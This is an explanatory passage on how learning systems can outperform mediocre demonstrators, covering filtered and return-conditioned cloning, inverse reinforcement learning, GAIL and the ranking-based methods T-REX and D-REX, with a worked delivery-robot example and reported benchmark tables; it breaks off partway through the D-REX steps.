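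Language models allow a larger test of voting, because researchers know the right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Voting among judges whose errors are correlated can therefore be worse than following the best judge, but a learner has to know which judge is best.

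The same thing happens when all the votes come from a single model. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers to each of 198 hard science questions from each of two small language models. Taking the most frequent answer instead of a random one lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because the gains on the remaining questions were larger. A low temperature can therefore improve the average while making mistakes more certain in many situations. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found that a model's wrong answers coincide more often when it reasons before answering, so better models won't necessarily make more independent mistakes.

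### Copying only the good runs

If the recordings come with scores, a learner can discard the low-scoring ones and clone the rest, as in the earlier example of cloning only the third demonstration. *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) calls this filtered behavior cloning.

Return-conditioned cloning keeps all the data but gives the policy an extra input, the return still to come. During training, this is the return that the recorded run went on to earn. When the policy acts, the user sets a high target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as the reward arrives. *Decision Transformer* (2021) does this with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simpler version, RvS, which matches Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated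 walking tasks with a much smaller network. A user can also request a return higher than any in the data, and Zhang and colleagues credit Decision Transformer with beating its best training run this way.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares filtering with RvS and with an improved version of RvS that gives good runs more weight and discourages the policy from straying far from the data. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

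| Source of the recordings | Filtered cloning | RvS | Improved RvS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 58.1 | 48.7 | 59.6 |
| Everything a learner did on its way to mediocre | 59.7 | 47.1 | 67.0 |
| Mediocre policy and expert | 104.3 | 98.1 | 102.9 |

Plain conditioning did worse than filtering in all three rows. On a simulated running robot with the mixed recordings of the second row, it scored -0.4, about the same as random actions, while filtering scored 40.6. The improved version had a clear advantage only in the second row. The paper suggests that even the best tenth of the runs there varied too much in quality for simple cloning.

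A high return can also come from luck. Suppose a shortcut past the loading dock gives a return of 4 one time in ten and -2 otherwise, while the main corridor always gives 1. Every recording with a return of 4 used the shortcut, so a robot asked for a return of 4 will take it and average -1.4. Training only on the recordings with the highest returns leads to the same choice. The economics survey therefore limits the claim that return conditioning finds the best policy mainly to environments with little randomness.

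These methods also need runs that someone has already judged. Filtering needs only a ranking, but the learner must decide how many runs to keep, and Decision Transformer points out that the only way to find the best cutoff is to try the resulting policies in the environment. Return conditioning needs numerical scores, including a reward at every step so that the program can update its target, and the delivery robot never receives those rewards.

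## Why is inferring a reward from demonstrations alone not enough?

Inverse reinforcement learning needs no scores because it searches for a reward function that explains the recorded behavior. In its strictest form, it keeps only rewards under which no policy does better than the demonstrator's. With a mediocre demonstrator, this excludes the true reward. Route A, for example, beats the operator's average by more than 5 points under the true reward. The operator's driving is optimal under every reward that remains, so the robot can't score higher by driving better.

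Practical methods relax this requirement. The best-known ones also end up with the demonstrator's return, in their case because they look for a policy that resembles the demonstrator's by some measure.

### Matching the operator's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, with unknown weights w. The expected return of a policy π is then

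J(π) = w · μ(π)

where μ(π) lists the expected total of each feature. For the delivery robot the features are deliveries and collisions, and the operator averages 4 and 4.33. Any policy with the same averages earns 0.5 × 4 - 0.5 × 4.33 = -0.17. It would also match the operator under any other weights, which is the attraction of the method, because the learner never has to find out what the weights are. If the two lists of averages are within a distance ε of each other, the returns differ by at most ε, as long as the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1.

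In each round, the algorithm picks the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is small enough. Suppose the five routes in the table are the only ones available, and the algorithm starts with the first demonstration's route.

1. The operator averages 2 more deliveries and 1.67 fewer collisions than this route. The weights therefore reward deliveries and penalize collisions, and the best route for them is route A.
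2. The mixture of these two routes that comes closest to the operator averages 4.08 deliveries and 4.44 collisions, slightly too many of each. The new weights penalize both, and the best route is now the second demonstration's.
3. A robot that takes the first demonstration's route on half of its runs, the second's on a third and route A on a sixth averages exactly 4 deliveries and 4.33 collisions. The margin is zero and the algorithm stops.

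The algorithm finds route A in the first round but uses it on only one run in six, because using it more often would move the averages away from the operator's. The final return is -0.17. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer could pick an acceptable policy from the collection by hand. The designer would pick route A, but that choice relies on a judgment that the demonstrations don't contain.

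### Maximum entropy and GAIL

Many mixtures of trajectories can match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, which shows no preference among trajectories beyond what the matching requires. When actions have predictable results, each trajectory τ has a probability proportional to exp(θ · f(τ)), where f(τ) lists the trajectory's feature totals and θ the fitted weights. This is the formula Jeon and colleagues use for demonstrations, with β set to 1.

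The learner adjusts the reward weights θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The gradient of this objective is the demonstrator's average features minus the learner's expected features, so the two are equal at the optimum. Ziebart and colleagues conclude that the learner then performs exactly as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true reward weights are.

With the five routes, the fitted weights are about -0.6 per delivery and -0.5 per collision. Deliveries are penalized because the operator averages 4 deliveries, while a random choice among the five routes would average 6. A robot that samples routes from the fitted distribution earns -0.17 on average. If it always took the route with the highest learned reward, it would repeat the first demonstration, whose return is -2.

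The weight on deliveries has the wrong sign because the example has so few options. In a real building, most possible routes deliver nothing, so the weight would probably be positive. If the operator chose routes as the maximum entropy formula assumes, enough data would reveal the true weights up to scale, and always taking the highest-scoring route would beat the operator. Like the low-temperature gain in chess, this improvement depends on an assumption about how the demonstrator goes wrong.

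Hand-picked features are a weakness of both methods. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) notes that matching a small set of features generally doesn't produce expert-like behavior unless the features are very carefully designed. Their method, GAIL, instead matches the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes it, a classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, while the policy learns to fool the classifier. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to minimizing the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, with a bonus for entropy. If the divergence reaches zero, the policy has the same expected return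 as the demonstrator under every reward that depends on states and actions, linear or not.

In the D-REX experiments, GAIL scored below the average demonstration on six of the nine tasks. On Hopper, however, it averaged 2,700, more than twice the score of the best demonstration. GAIL tries to match the demonstrator's occupancy measure, and a policy that did so would only have equalled the average demonstration. GAIL must therefore have missed that target by a wide margin, in a way that happened to raise its score. Brown and colleagues don't explain why.

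### Too many explanations for the same driving

If every state has a reward of zero, every policy has a return of zero, and every policy is therefore optimal. The all-zero reward explains the operator's driving, the saboteur's and anyone else's. Ng and Russell, who first studied the problem formally in 2000, pointed out that many of the rewards consistent with a demonstrator are degenerate, as Castro, Li and Zhang recount in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019). They suggested choosing a reward that makes the demonstrator's policy look much better than the alternatives. Margins and maximum entropy are ways of picking one reward from the many that fit, but they add no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. (A single strict comparison excludes the all-zero reward, because it gives both trajectories the same return.)

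Mediocre demonstrators cause a deeper problem, because their behavior depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent the second factor as a planner, a function p that turns a reward R into a policy. A planner and a reward explain a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π and any reward, such a planner exists, because p can be the function that produces π whatever the reward is.

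If a demonstrator is known to act optimally, watching them in enough different environments can resolve the ambiguity that matters about their reward. This doesn't work when the planner, the process that turns their reward into behavior, is unknown, because it could be anything in the new environments too. Whatever policy the learner follows, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward that fits everything it has seen.

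Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out such contrived planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. One very short explanation is that the operator greedily collects immediate reward, and that the reward is 1 for whatever the operator does and 0 for everything else. A believable account of a person, with their biases and lapses of attention, takes more code. Reversing the signs of the true reward and pairing it with a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given also takes almost no extra code. This pairing is a slightly more extreme version of the clumsy saboteur. The argument depends on the programming language, and the paper makes it only semi-formally, for "reasonable" languages.

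They argue that the learner needs some assumptions about the reward or the planner that no amount of observation can supply. These assumptions can be modest. People often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share some such assumptions.

The argument still partly applies to comparisons. A judge who reliably picks the worse attempt under the reversed reward makes the same judgments as an honest judge under the true one. The Bradley-Terry model excludes the first judge by requiring β to be at least zero. Still, assuming that a judge is trying to pick the better attempt seems much safer than assuming a complete model of how a bad driver drives.

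### Three actions and a renovation

Even an optimal demonstrator can leave out important information. Castro and colleagues give a small example that Brown and colleagues adapt as Proposition 1 of the D-REX paper. From its starting state, a robot can take action a, b or c, which lead to states s₁, s₂ and s₃ respectively. The true rewards are 1 for s₁, -100 for s₂ and 0 for s₃, so a is the best action and b is far worse than c.

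An optimal demonstrator always takes action a, which leads to s₁. A learned reward of 1 for s₁ and 0 for the other two states explains this behavior, but it treats b and c, which lead to s₂ and s₃, as equally good. This mistake is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose a renovation makes a lead to s₂, so that c is now the best choice. All three actions score 0 under the learned reward, and a robot that breaks ties at random ends up in s₂, where the true reward is -100, two times out of three. If a judge had ranked the original trajectories with a first, c second and b third, the learned reward would have to put s₃ above s₂, and the robot would take c.

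The proposition only shows that such cases exist. It also assumes an optimal demonstrator, whereas a mediocre one might always take c. Inverse reinforcement learning could then reward s₃ alone, and the robot would keep taking c. Ranking c above b would not fix this by itself, since it gives no information about a. To prefer s₁, the learned reward would have to rely on features that s₁ shares with the states the judge has ranked.

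Castro and colleagues also tested ranked demonstrators on a 16-by-16 grid where even rows were better than odd ones, a difference the optimal policy didn't reveal. Their method learned from policies of four ranks and performed at least 20% better than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. However, the lower-ranked policies were well suited to the test because they differed in which rows they used. The manuscript dates from a rejected 2011 submission, and Castro writes in a preamble that he would not send it out for review in its current form.

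### What a little extra knowledge can do

Suppose the robot's designer tells it that deliveries are good and collisions are bad, but not how much either matters. The operator averages 4 deliveries and 4.33 collisions, so a policy that averages more deliveries and fewer collisions beats that average whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire (2008) used this idea to outperform demonstrators without any rankings. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) gives the general condition, which is that the policy must do no worse than the average demonstration on any feature and strictly better on at least one.

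Route A meets the condition, but Route B doesn't because it has more collisions as well as more deliveries, and we can't tell from the signs alone whether that trade is worthwhile. Knowing the signs also rules out the saboteur's reward. Brown and colleagues object that the method requires hand-crafted features with known signs and has to solve the whole planning problem repeatedly.

Subdominance minimization, which Ziebart and three coauthors introduced in 2022, uses the same knowledge but tries to beat every demonstration instead of the average. It describes each trajectory by features for which less is better. The subdominance of trajectory ξ relative to a demonstration ξ̃ is

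Σₖ max(0, αₖ·(fₖ(ξ) - fₖ(ξ̃)) + 1)

where fₖ is the k-th feature and 1/αₖ is the margin by which the learner should win on it. For the delivery robot the features could be collisions and deliveries short of ten. With both α's set to 1, route A has a subdominance of 0 relative to all three demonstrations. Relative to the third demonstration, the second scores 5 and route B scores 10, all of it from collisions. The learner looks for behavior with the lowest average subdominance and learns the α's along the way.

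Memarrast and colleagues applied this to decisions about people, using one dataset on household income and another on reoffending. The four features were the error rate and three measures of unequal treatment between groups. For each dataset, existing fairness algorithms produced 50 sets of reference decisions, either from clean data or from data in which the researchers had corrupted 20% of the labels and group memberships. The new classifier beat between 96% and 100% of the reference sets on all four measures at once.

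A classifier can beat the demonstrations without being the best available. On the clean reoffending data, an older method also beat every reference set, and it scored better than the new classifier on three of the four measures. The comparison also involved no human decisions. Memarrast and colleagues warn that if the demonstrators are not well-intentioned, a classifier could beat them on every measure and still be unfair.

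### Declaring how bad each demonstrator is

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a different kind of knowledge, an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within its limit. The method needs no model of the demonstrators' mistakes.

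With one poor demonstrator, this limit rules out very little. Under the true reward, the operator falls 5.17 short of route A, so the limit must be at least 5.17 to keep that reward. Under the saboteur's reward, the operator falls only 1.83 short of the best route, so that reward also remains, as does the all-zero reward. Demonstrators with different strengths narrow the set of possible rewards much further. Kim and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators together cover enough of the task, the policy that is optimal under the true reward is nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if no single demonstrator comes close to it.

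They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that the demonstrators could use as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from everyone else's. The scores below, averaged over 20 random maps, measure how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, so lower is better.

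| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Limits on shortfall | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Limits on shortfall | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When every demonstrator was poor, adding 19 more barely improved maximum entropy, because it fits the reward to what demonstrators do most often, and most of them miss any given portal. A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools correctly and made incorrect calls to the other four. The model trained with limits on shortfall scored the correct response above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for a constant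 reward. The test did not measure how well a policy trained on those scores would perform.

Rankings also work poorly with such specialists, because there is no order to learn from if all the demonstrators are equally good overall. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which a ranking-based method like T-REX keeps a fixed error, while their own method can get arbitrarily close to the right answer. They left rankings out of the grid results, reporting that rankings did worse there than both other methods.

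Kim and colleagues still have to choose among the remaining rewards, which can include a constant reward. They choose the one that gives the demonstrators the largest lead over a baseline policy that is known, or assumed, to be much worse. That assumption is itself a comparison. The limits on shortfall are also hard to obtain in practice. When they are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation set, which again requires some way to tell good performance from bad.

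## How does T-REX turn a ranking of poor demonstrations into a better policy?

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) starts with a set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Most inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, whereas Brown and colleagues look for one that explains their ranking. Under such a reward, every demonstration can score poorly, so a policy trained to maximize it could outperform them all.

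### From ranked attempts to a reward

The algorithm uses only the states in each demonstration, so the learner doesn't need to know which actions the demonstrator took. It works as follows:

1. Pick two demonstrations at random and cut a snippet of the same length from each. The snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration counts as the better one.
2. Feed each state in the two snippets to a neural network, which outputs a reward for that state. Add up the rewards in each snippet.
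3. Adjust the network so that the better snippet is more likely to have the higher total. Repeat with thousands of pairs.
4. Stop changing the network, and use reinforcement learning to find a policy that collects as much of the learned reward as possible.

Step 3 minimizes the loss

L(θ) = -Σ log( exp R(τⱼ) / [exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ)] )

where θ stands for the network's parameters, R(τ) is the sum of the network's rewards over the states in τ, and the outer sum runs over pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability with β set to 1 and the learned return in place of the true one. A pair adds almost nothing to the loss if the network confidently predicts the right winner, and a lot if it confidently predicts the wrong one.

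The table below gives this loss for five candidate rewards for the delivery robot. Here the loss compares whole demonstrations instead of snippets, with the third ranked above the second and the second above the first.

| Reward per delivery | Reward per collision | Loss | Best of the five routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | -0.5 (true) | 0.36 | Route A |
| 1 | -1 | 0.07 | Route A |
| 0 | 0 | 2.08 | All tied |
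| -0.5 (saboteur) | 0.5 (saboteur) | 7.36 | First demonstration and route B |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.59 | Route B |

Doubling the true weights lowers the loss, although the robot would drive the same way. A consistent ranking therefore doesn't determine the scale of the reward, and Brown and colleagues rescale the network's output before using it. The reward in the last row is more worrying because it has the wrong sign for collisions yet agrees with the whole ranking. It would send the robot down route B, for a true return of -2.

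T-REX fits the network as an ordinary classification problem and computes a policy only at the end, while Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to compute a new policy in every round. The difference matters for tasks like Atari games, where a single run of reinforcement learning can take hours or days, as Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*.

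The learned reward then stays fixed, even if the policy reaches states unlike any in the demonstrations. For demonstrators of unknown skill, *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead alternates between training the policy and refining the scoring model on the policy's own attempts.

### What each comparison rules out

As before, let w₁ be the reward per delivery and w₂ the reward per collision. The third demonstration beats the second only if 2w₁ - w₂ > 0. The second beats the first only if 2w₁ - 2w₂ > 0, and the third beats the first only if 4w₁ - 3w₂ > 0.

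Each of these inequalities limits the weights to one side of a line through the origin. With more than two weights, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and each side is a half-space. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) describes how a learner intersects these half-spaces as a user makes more choices. If users also report how strongly they prefer one path, the remaining region can shrink further, in some cases to the boundary itself.

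The true weights satisfy all three inequalities, because each inequality just means that one demonstration has a higher true return than another. Accurate comparisons therefore never rule out the true weights. The all-zero reward and the saboteur's reward violate all three inequalities.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so only their direction matters, as *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) notes. For two weights, the possible directions form a circle. Comparing the third demonstration with the second removes half of it, or 180 degrees. Comparing the second with the first removes only 18 degrees more, because the second improves on the first in much the same way as the third improves on the second. Comparing the third with the first removes nothing more, because its inequality is the sum of the other two. That leaves about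 162 degrees, or 45% of the circle.

The same redundancy affects any ranking of whole trajectories. Twelve demonstrations give 66 comparisons, but the 11 between neighbors in the ranking imply the other 55.

In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves at most as large a region of possible weights as knowing the optimal policy. They also estimate how fast the region shrinks. If the comparisons are random, each one eliminates about half of the wrong weights that remain, so removing x% of them takes

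k = log₂(1 / (1 - x/100))

comparisons. Seven are enough to remove 99%. The proof uses several simplifying assumptions, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample random constraints of this kind in practice. By this formula, three comparisons would leave 12.5% of the wrong weights, far less than the 45% of all directions that remain for the delivery robot.

This is still enough to identify a route better than the best demonstration. Route A has four more deliveries and three fewer collisions than the third demonstration, and the third has the same advantage over the first. The judge ranked the third above the first, so any reward that matches this ranking must also rank route A above the third, even though nobody demonstrated route A.

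Route B has more of both deliveries and collisions than the third demonstration, so it doesn't continue the pattern. It scores higher than route A in about 36 of the remaining 162 degrees. If the operator had also driven route B, and the judge had ranked it just below the second demonstration, only 90 degrees would remain, and route A would score higher in all of them. So a bad demonstration that fails in a new way can teach the learner more than another one like those it already has.

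The half-space picture also applies to the last layer of T-REX's network, which computes a weighted sum of features learned by the earlier layers rather than hand-picked features such as deliveries. Brown, Coleman and colleagues use this in Bayesian REX, a variant that freezes the earlier layers and draws many sets of weights for the last one, favoring those that fit the comparisons. It can draw 100,000 sets in five minutes on a laptop. T-REX itself returns a single reward and doesn't indicate how many others would explain the ranking equally well.

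### Snippets

A dozen demonstrations are very little data for a neural network, but taking snippets from them provides many more examples. In the simulated robot tasks, each demonstration lasted 1,000 steps and each snippet 50, so a snippet could start in 951 places. Nine demonstrations form 36 pairs, which gives over 32 million possible pairs of snippets, and Brown and colleagues sampled 5,000 of them.

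Some of these labels are wrong. A snippet of the delivery robot's third demonstration might include a collision, while the snippet from the first includes a delivery. T-REX would still label the snippet with the collision as the better one. The method relies on the better demonstration supplying the better snippet in most pairs.

The half-space argument still holds when snippets start in different states, as they usually do, and the different starts can even help. Larian and colleagues prove that comparing trajectories with different starting states can rule out rewards that are consistent with a person's corrections to a trajectory, because a correction compares only trajectories that start from the same state.

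In most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier in its game than the snippet from the worse one. This removed pairs that compared the late stages of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and it worked better than choosing snippets freely. It also encourages the network to give higher rewards to later stages of a game. This suits Breakout, where the wall of bricks shrinks during play, but it would help less with a delivery robot whose last hour of work looks much like its first.

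Snippets don't suit every task. In the racing game Enduro, a reward trained on them led to a policy that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues used whole games instead, keeping only every third to sixth frame. They knew the change was necessary because they had the true score, which someone using T-REX on a new task would not have. *SPLASH!* (2025), which adapts the approach to long adversarial tasks, describes another likely difficulty: different sections of a long task may not be comparable.

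### Where the demonstrations came from

The demonstrators in the main experiments were reinforcement learning programs trained only briefly on the true reward. Brown and colleagues saved copies of each program as it learned, recorded one attempt by each copy and ranked the attempts by their true returns. They used 12 attempts for each Atari game and between 9 and 40 for the simulated robots. They grouped the robot attempts into stages and included better attempts at the later stages.

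This setup favors T-REX in two ways. The rankings contain no mistakes except those introduced by using snippets. (Brown and colleagues also tried rankings by crowd workers and by time of recording.) The demonstrations also come from a program that was improving at the task, so they may resemble the delivery robot's three attempts, where each improves on the last in a similar way and continuing the same changes would bring further improvement. Attempts by unrelated people may not follow this pattern.

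For the robots, Brown and colleagues also combined the learned reward with the simulator's standard penalty for using a lot of force, so the network did not have to learn that penalty. The penalty alone did not produce any forward movement.

For Atari, T-REX hid the score and the number of lives on the screen. Otherwise the reward network could have reproduced the ranking from the score alone, for example by counting its digits, without learning anything about the game. T-REX also hid other indicators in particular games, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and the number of remaining enemy ships in Beam Rider. Choosing what to hide takes some knowledge of each game.

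T-REX then passes each predicted reward through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Every additional frame of play therefore earns a positive reward, which favors policies that stay alive longer, whatever the reward network has learned.

### Walking robots

Both the demonstrators and the final policies were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The tasks were to make three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and the four-legged Ant) move forward as fast as possible without falling. The learned reward was the average output of five networks.

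Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with GAIL and with Behavioral Cloning from Observation (BCO), which guesses the demonstrator's actions from successive states and then clones them. The numbers below are distances traveled. For T-REX they are averages over five training runs with five trials each.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | PPO with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
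| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.52 | 46.90 | 7.71 | 7.39 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 44.98 | 61.56 | 23.59 | 8.42 | 199.11 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.87 | 143.40 | 57.13 | 26.28 | 199.11 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.70 | 15.13 | 3.52 | 8.09 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.40 | 10.10 | 4.41 | 10.99 | 15.94 |
| Hopper 3 | 7.95 | 15.80 | 4.58 | 12.63 | 15.94 |
| Ant 1 | 1.56 | 4.93 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 182.23 |
| Ant 2 | 54.64 | 7.34 | 26.56 | 5.84 | 182.23 |

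HalfCheetah gives the clearest evidence of extrapolation. T-REX beat the best demonstration at every stage, while both baselines fell short of it. The stage 1 demonstrators crawled, and the T-REX policy also crawled, but much faster. It learned a nearly optimal gait only at stage 3, when the demonstrations were much better. Even then, it travelled only 72% as far as PPO did with the true reward.

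On Hopper, T-REX did about as well as PPO with the true reward at stages 1 and 3, although the best demonstrations went at most half as far. But GAIL, which had no ranking, also beat the best demonstration at all three stages and beat T-REX at stage 2. GAIL did surprisingly well on Hopper in the D-REX experiments too. Something about the task seems to let policies beat these demonstrators without any ranking, so the Hopper results are weaker evidence of the value of rankings than the HalfCheetah results.

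T-REX failed on Ant. At stage 2, the best of its 40 ranked demonstrations covered 54.64, but its policy covered only 7.34, so cloning the best demonstration would have been better. At stage 1, its policy covered 4.93, which beat the best demonstration but was under 3% of what the robot could cover.

### Atari games

Brown and colleagues trained PPO on the learned reward for 50 million frames per game with three random seeds. They reported results for the seed with the best average true score over 30 trials.

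| Game | T-REX | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | GAIL | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 3,335.7 | 1,332 | 686.0 | 355.5 | 568 |
| Breakout | 221.3 | 32 | 14.5 | 0.28 | 13 |
| Enduro | 586.8 | 84 | 39.8 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Hero | 0 | 13,235 | 6,742.0 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | -2.0 | -6 | -15.6 | -21 | -21 |
| Q*bert | 32,345.8 | 800 | 627 | 0 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 747.3 | 600 | 373.3 | 0 | 0 |
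| Space Invaders | 1,032.5 | 600 | 332.9 | 370.2 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, which is the stronger of the two senses of "better than the demonstrator". In Breakout and Enduro it scored about seven times as much. In Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235, it scored nothing at all. (The Q*bert score came from an exploit that none of the demonstrations had used, and the Pong policy also behaved oddly.)

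Choosing the best of three seeds, as the D-REX study did, requires the true score, so a user could not do it on a task without one. It also inflates the results. That inflation can hardly explain a sevenfold improvement, but it matters more for Seaquest, where T-REX scored only 25% above the best demonstration. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019), an early version of Bayesian REX, gives a partial check. It started from networks that T-REX had trained and fitted new rewards to the same 12 demonstrations in each of five games. Policies that optimized the most probable reward beat the best demonstration in every game except Seaquest.

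Beating the baselines in seven games is weaker evidence, because a method that merely copied the demonstrators well would also have won most of the comparisons. BCO scored below the average demonstration in every game. GAIL beat that average only in Space Invaders, even though Brown and colleagues gave it ten demonstrations from the best available demonstrator.

The demonstrators also played poorly, and although T-REX's policies were much better, most were still not good players. Brown and colleagues list the best demonstrations that Ibarz and colleagues had used in a 2018 study of Atari games, and seven games appear in both studies. T-REX's policies scored below those demonstrations in six of the seven. In Seaquest, T-REX scored 747 and the best demonstration scored 101,120. T-REX was ahead only in Breakout, with 221 against 79.

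### Checking the learned reward directly

A policy can fail because the learned reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning didn't optimize it well. Brown and colleagues therefore also tested the reward on its own, using what they call extrapolation plots. Each point is one trajectory, with its true return on the horizontal axis and its predicted return, the sum of the learned rewards, on the vertical axis. The plots include many trajectories much better than any demonstration used to train the network. If the reward extrapolates, these points continue the upward trend of the demonstrations. The predicted returns are rescaled to the range of the true ones, so the plots show whether the order and trend are right, but not whether the scale is.

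The plots showed accurate extrapolation for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The correlation was weaker for Pong, Q*bert and Hero. Among the robots, Ant had a weaker correlation than the other two, which fits its poor result at stage 2. The plots mostly agree with the scores, but T-REX beat the demonstrators by the widest margin in Q*bert, where the correlation was among the weaker ones. A learned reward can therefore lead to a high score without ranking good play correctly.

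A plot can also look fine when the reward is bad, because it shows only the trajectories included in it. For example, the delivery reward of 1 per delivery and 0.5 per collision gives the three demonstrations predicted returns of 5, 6 and 7.5, and gives route A 10. Predicted return rises with true return across these four, as it should. But route B gets 14, although its true return is -2. A plot without route B would not reveal the problem, and a robot that optimized this reward would choose route B.

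Brown and colleagues also looked for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In Space Invaders, the highest-reward screen had no aliens left and its barriers intact. No demonstration had cleared the screen, so the network correctly predicted a high reward for a state better than any in the demonstrations. In Enduro, the highest-reward screen showed the car passing another, and the lowest showed it falling behind. In Hero, they found the highest-reward screen difficult to interpret.

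### Results from other implementations

The documentation of DI-engine, a reinforcement learning library, reports a separate test of T-REX on a simulated lunar lander. The demonstrations again came from a PPO program at different points in its training. The best demonstration scored about -50, and the policy trained with T-REX reached 200.

In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) used T-REX where the learner can't practice at all. They designed the method for video games, where developers have recordings of many players but often no reward function. It fits a reward function to ranked snippets, uses it to label every recorded state, and trains a policy on the recordings alone. They ranked the trajectories by true return instead of asking people.

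On 12 standard datasets of simulated walking robots, where an expert scores 100, behavior cloning averaged 48.6, training on the true reward averaged 82.7, and TROFI averaged 84.8. The way Sestini and colleagues chose their results explains much of TROFI's lead over the true reward. They tried ranking all, half, a tenth or a twentieth of the trajectories, and the 84.8 average uses whichever share did best on each dataset. With the same share on every dataset, TROFI averaged between 80.0 and 82.3, slightly below training on the true reward.

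Even so, ranking 5% of the trajectories was enough for an average of 80.3. But the training method penalizes the policy for choosing actions unlike the recorded ones, so the learned reward didn't have to score behavior as far from the data as in the Atari experiments.

### Demonstrations by novice players

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on human demonstrations. They took recordings of novices from the Atari Grand Challenge, a public dataset, removed recordings with duplicate scores, and selected 12 for each of five games. They trained with the same settings as before and again reported the best of three seeds.

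| Game | Best novice game | Average novice game | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 1,275.0 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 818.3 | 550.7 |
| Q*bert | 875 | 439.6 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 290.0 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 2,864.3 | 20,000.2 |

T-REX clearly outscored the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. In Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, it scored below the novices' average. Both are maze games in which the player has to balance several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. Brown and colleagues note that Hero is a similar game.

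A reward for each state may not be enough in such games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player must fetch a key to open a door, and a learner that tries actions almost at random will rarely do this, even with a fairly accurate reward. The scores alone don't show whether the learned reward or the search for a policy caused the failure.

The people in this experiment provided only the demonstrations, and the rankings came from the games' true scores. The results therefore show that T-REX can learn from novices' play, but not whether novices could have ranked their own games well enough.

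## Can rankings be produced without a human judge?

In T-REX's main experiments, the rankings came from the true scores. On a new task, a person would have to rank the attempts, which is tedious and hard to do accurately when the attempts are about equally good. Brown and colleagues therefore developed D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), which starts from unranked demonstrations and creates a ranking by deliberately making a policy worse.

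### Ranking by noise

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone many times at several noise levels. At noise level ε, replace each action with a random one with probability ε.
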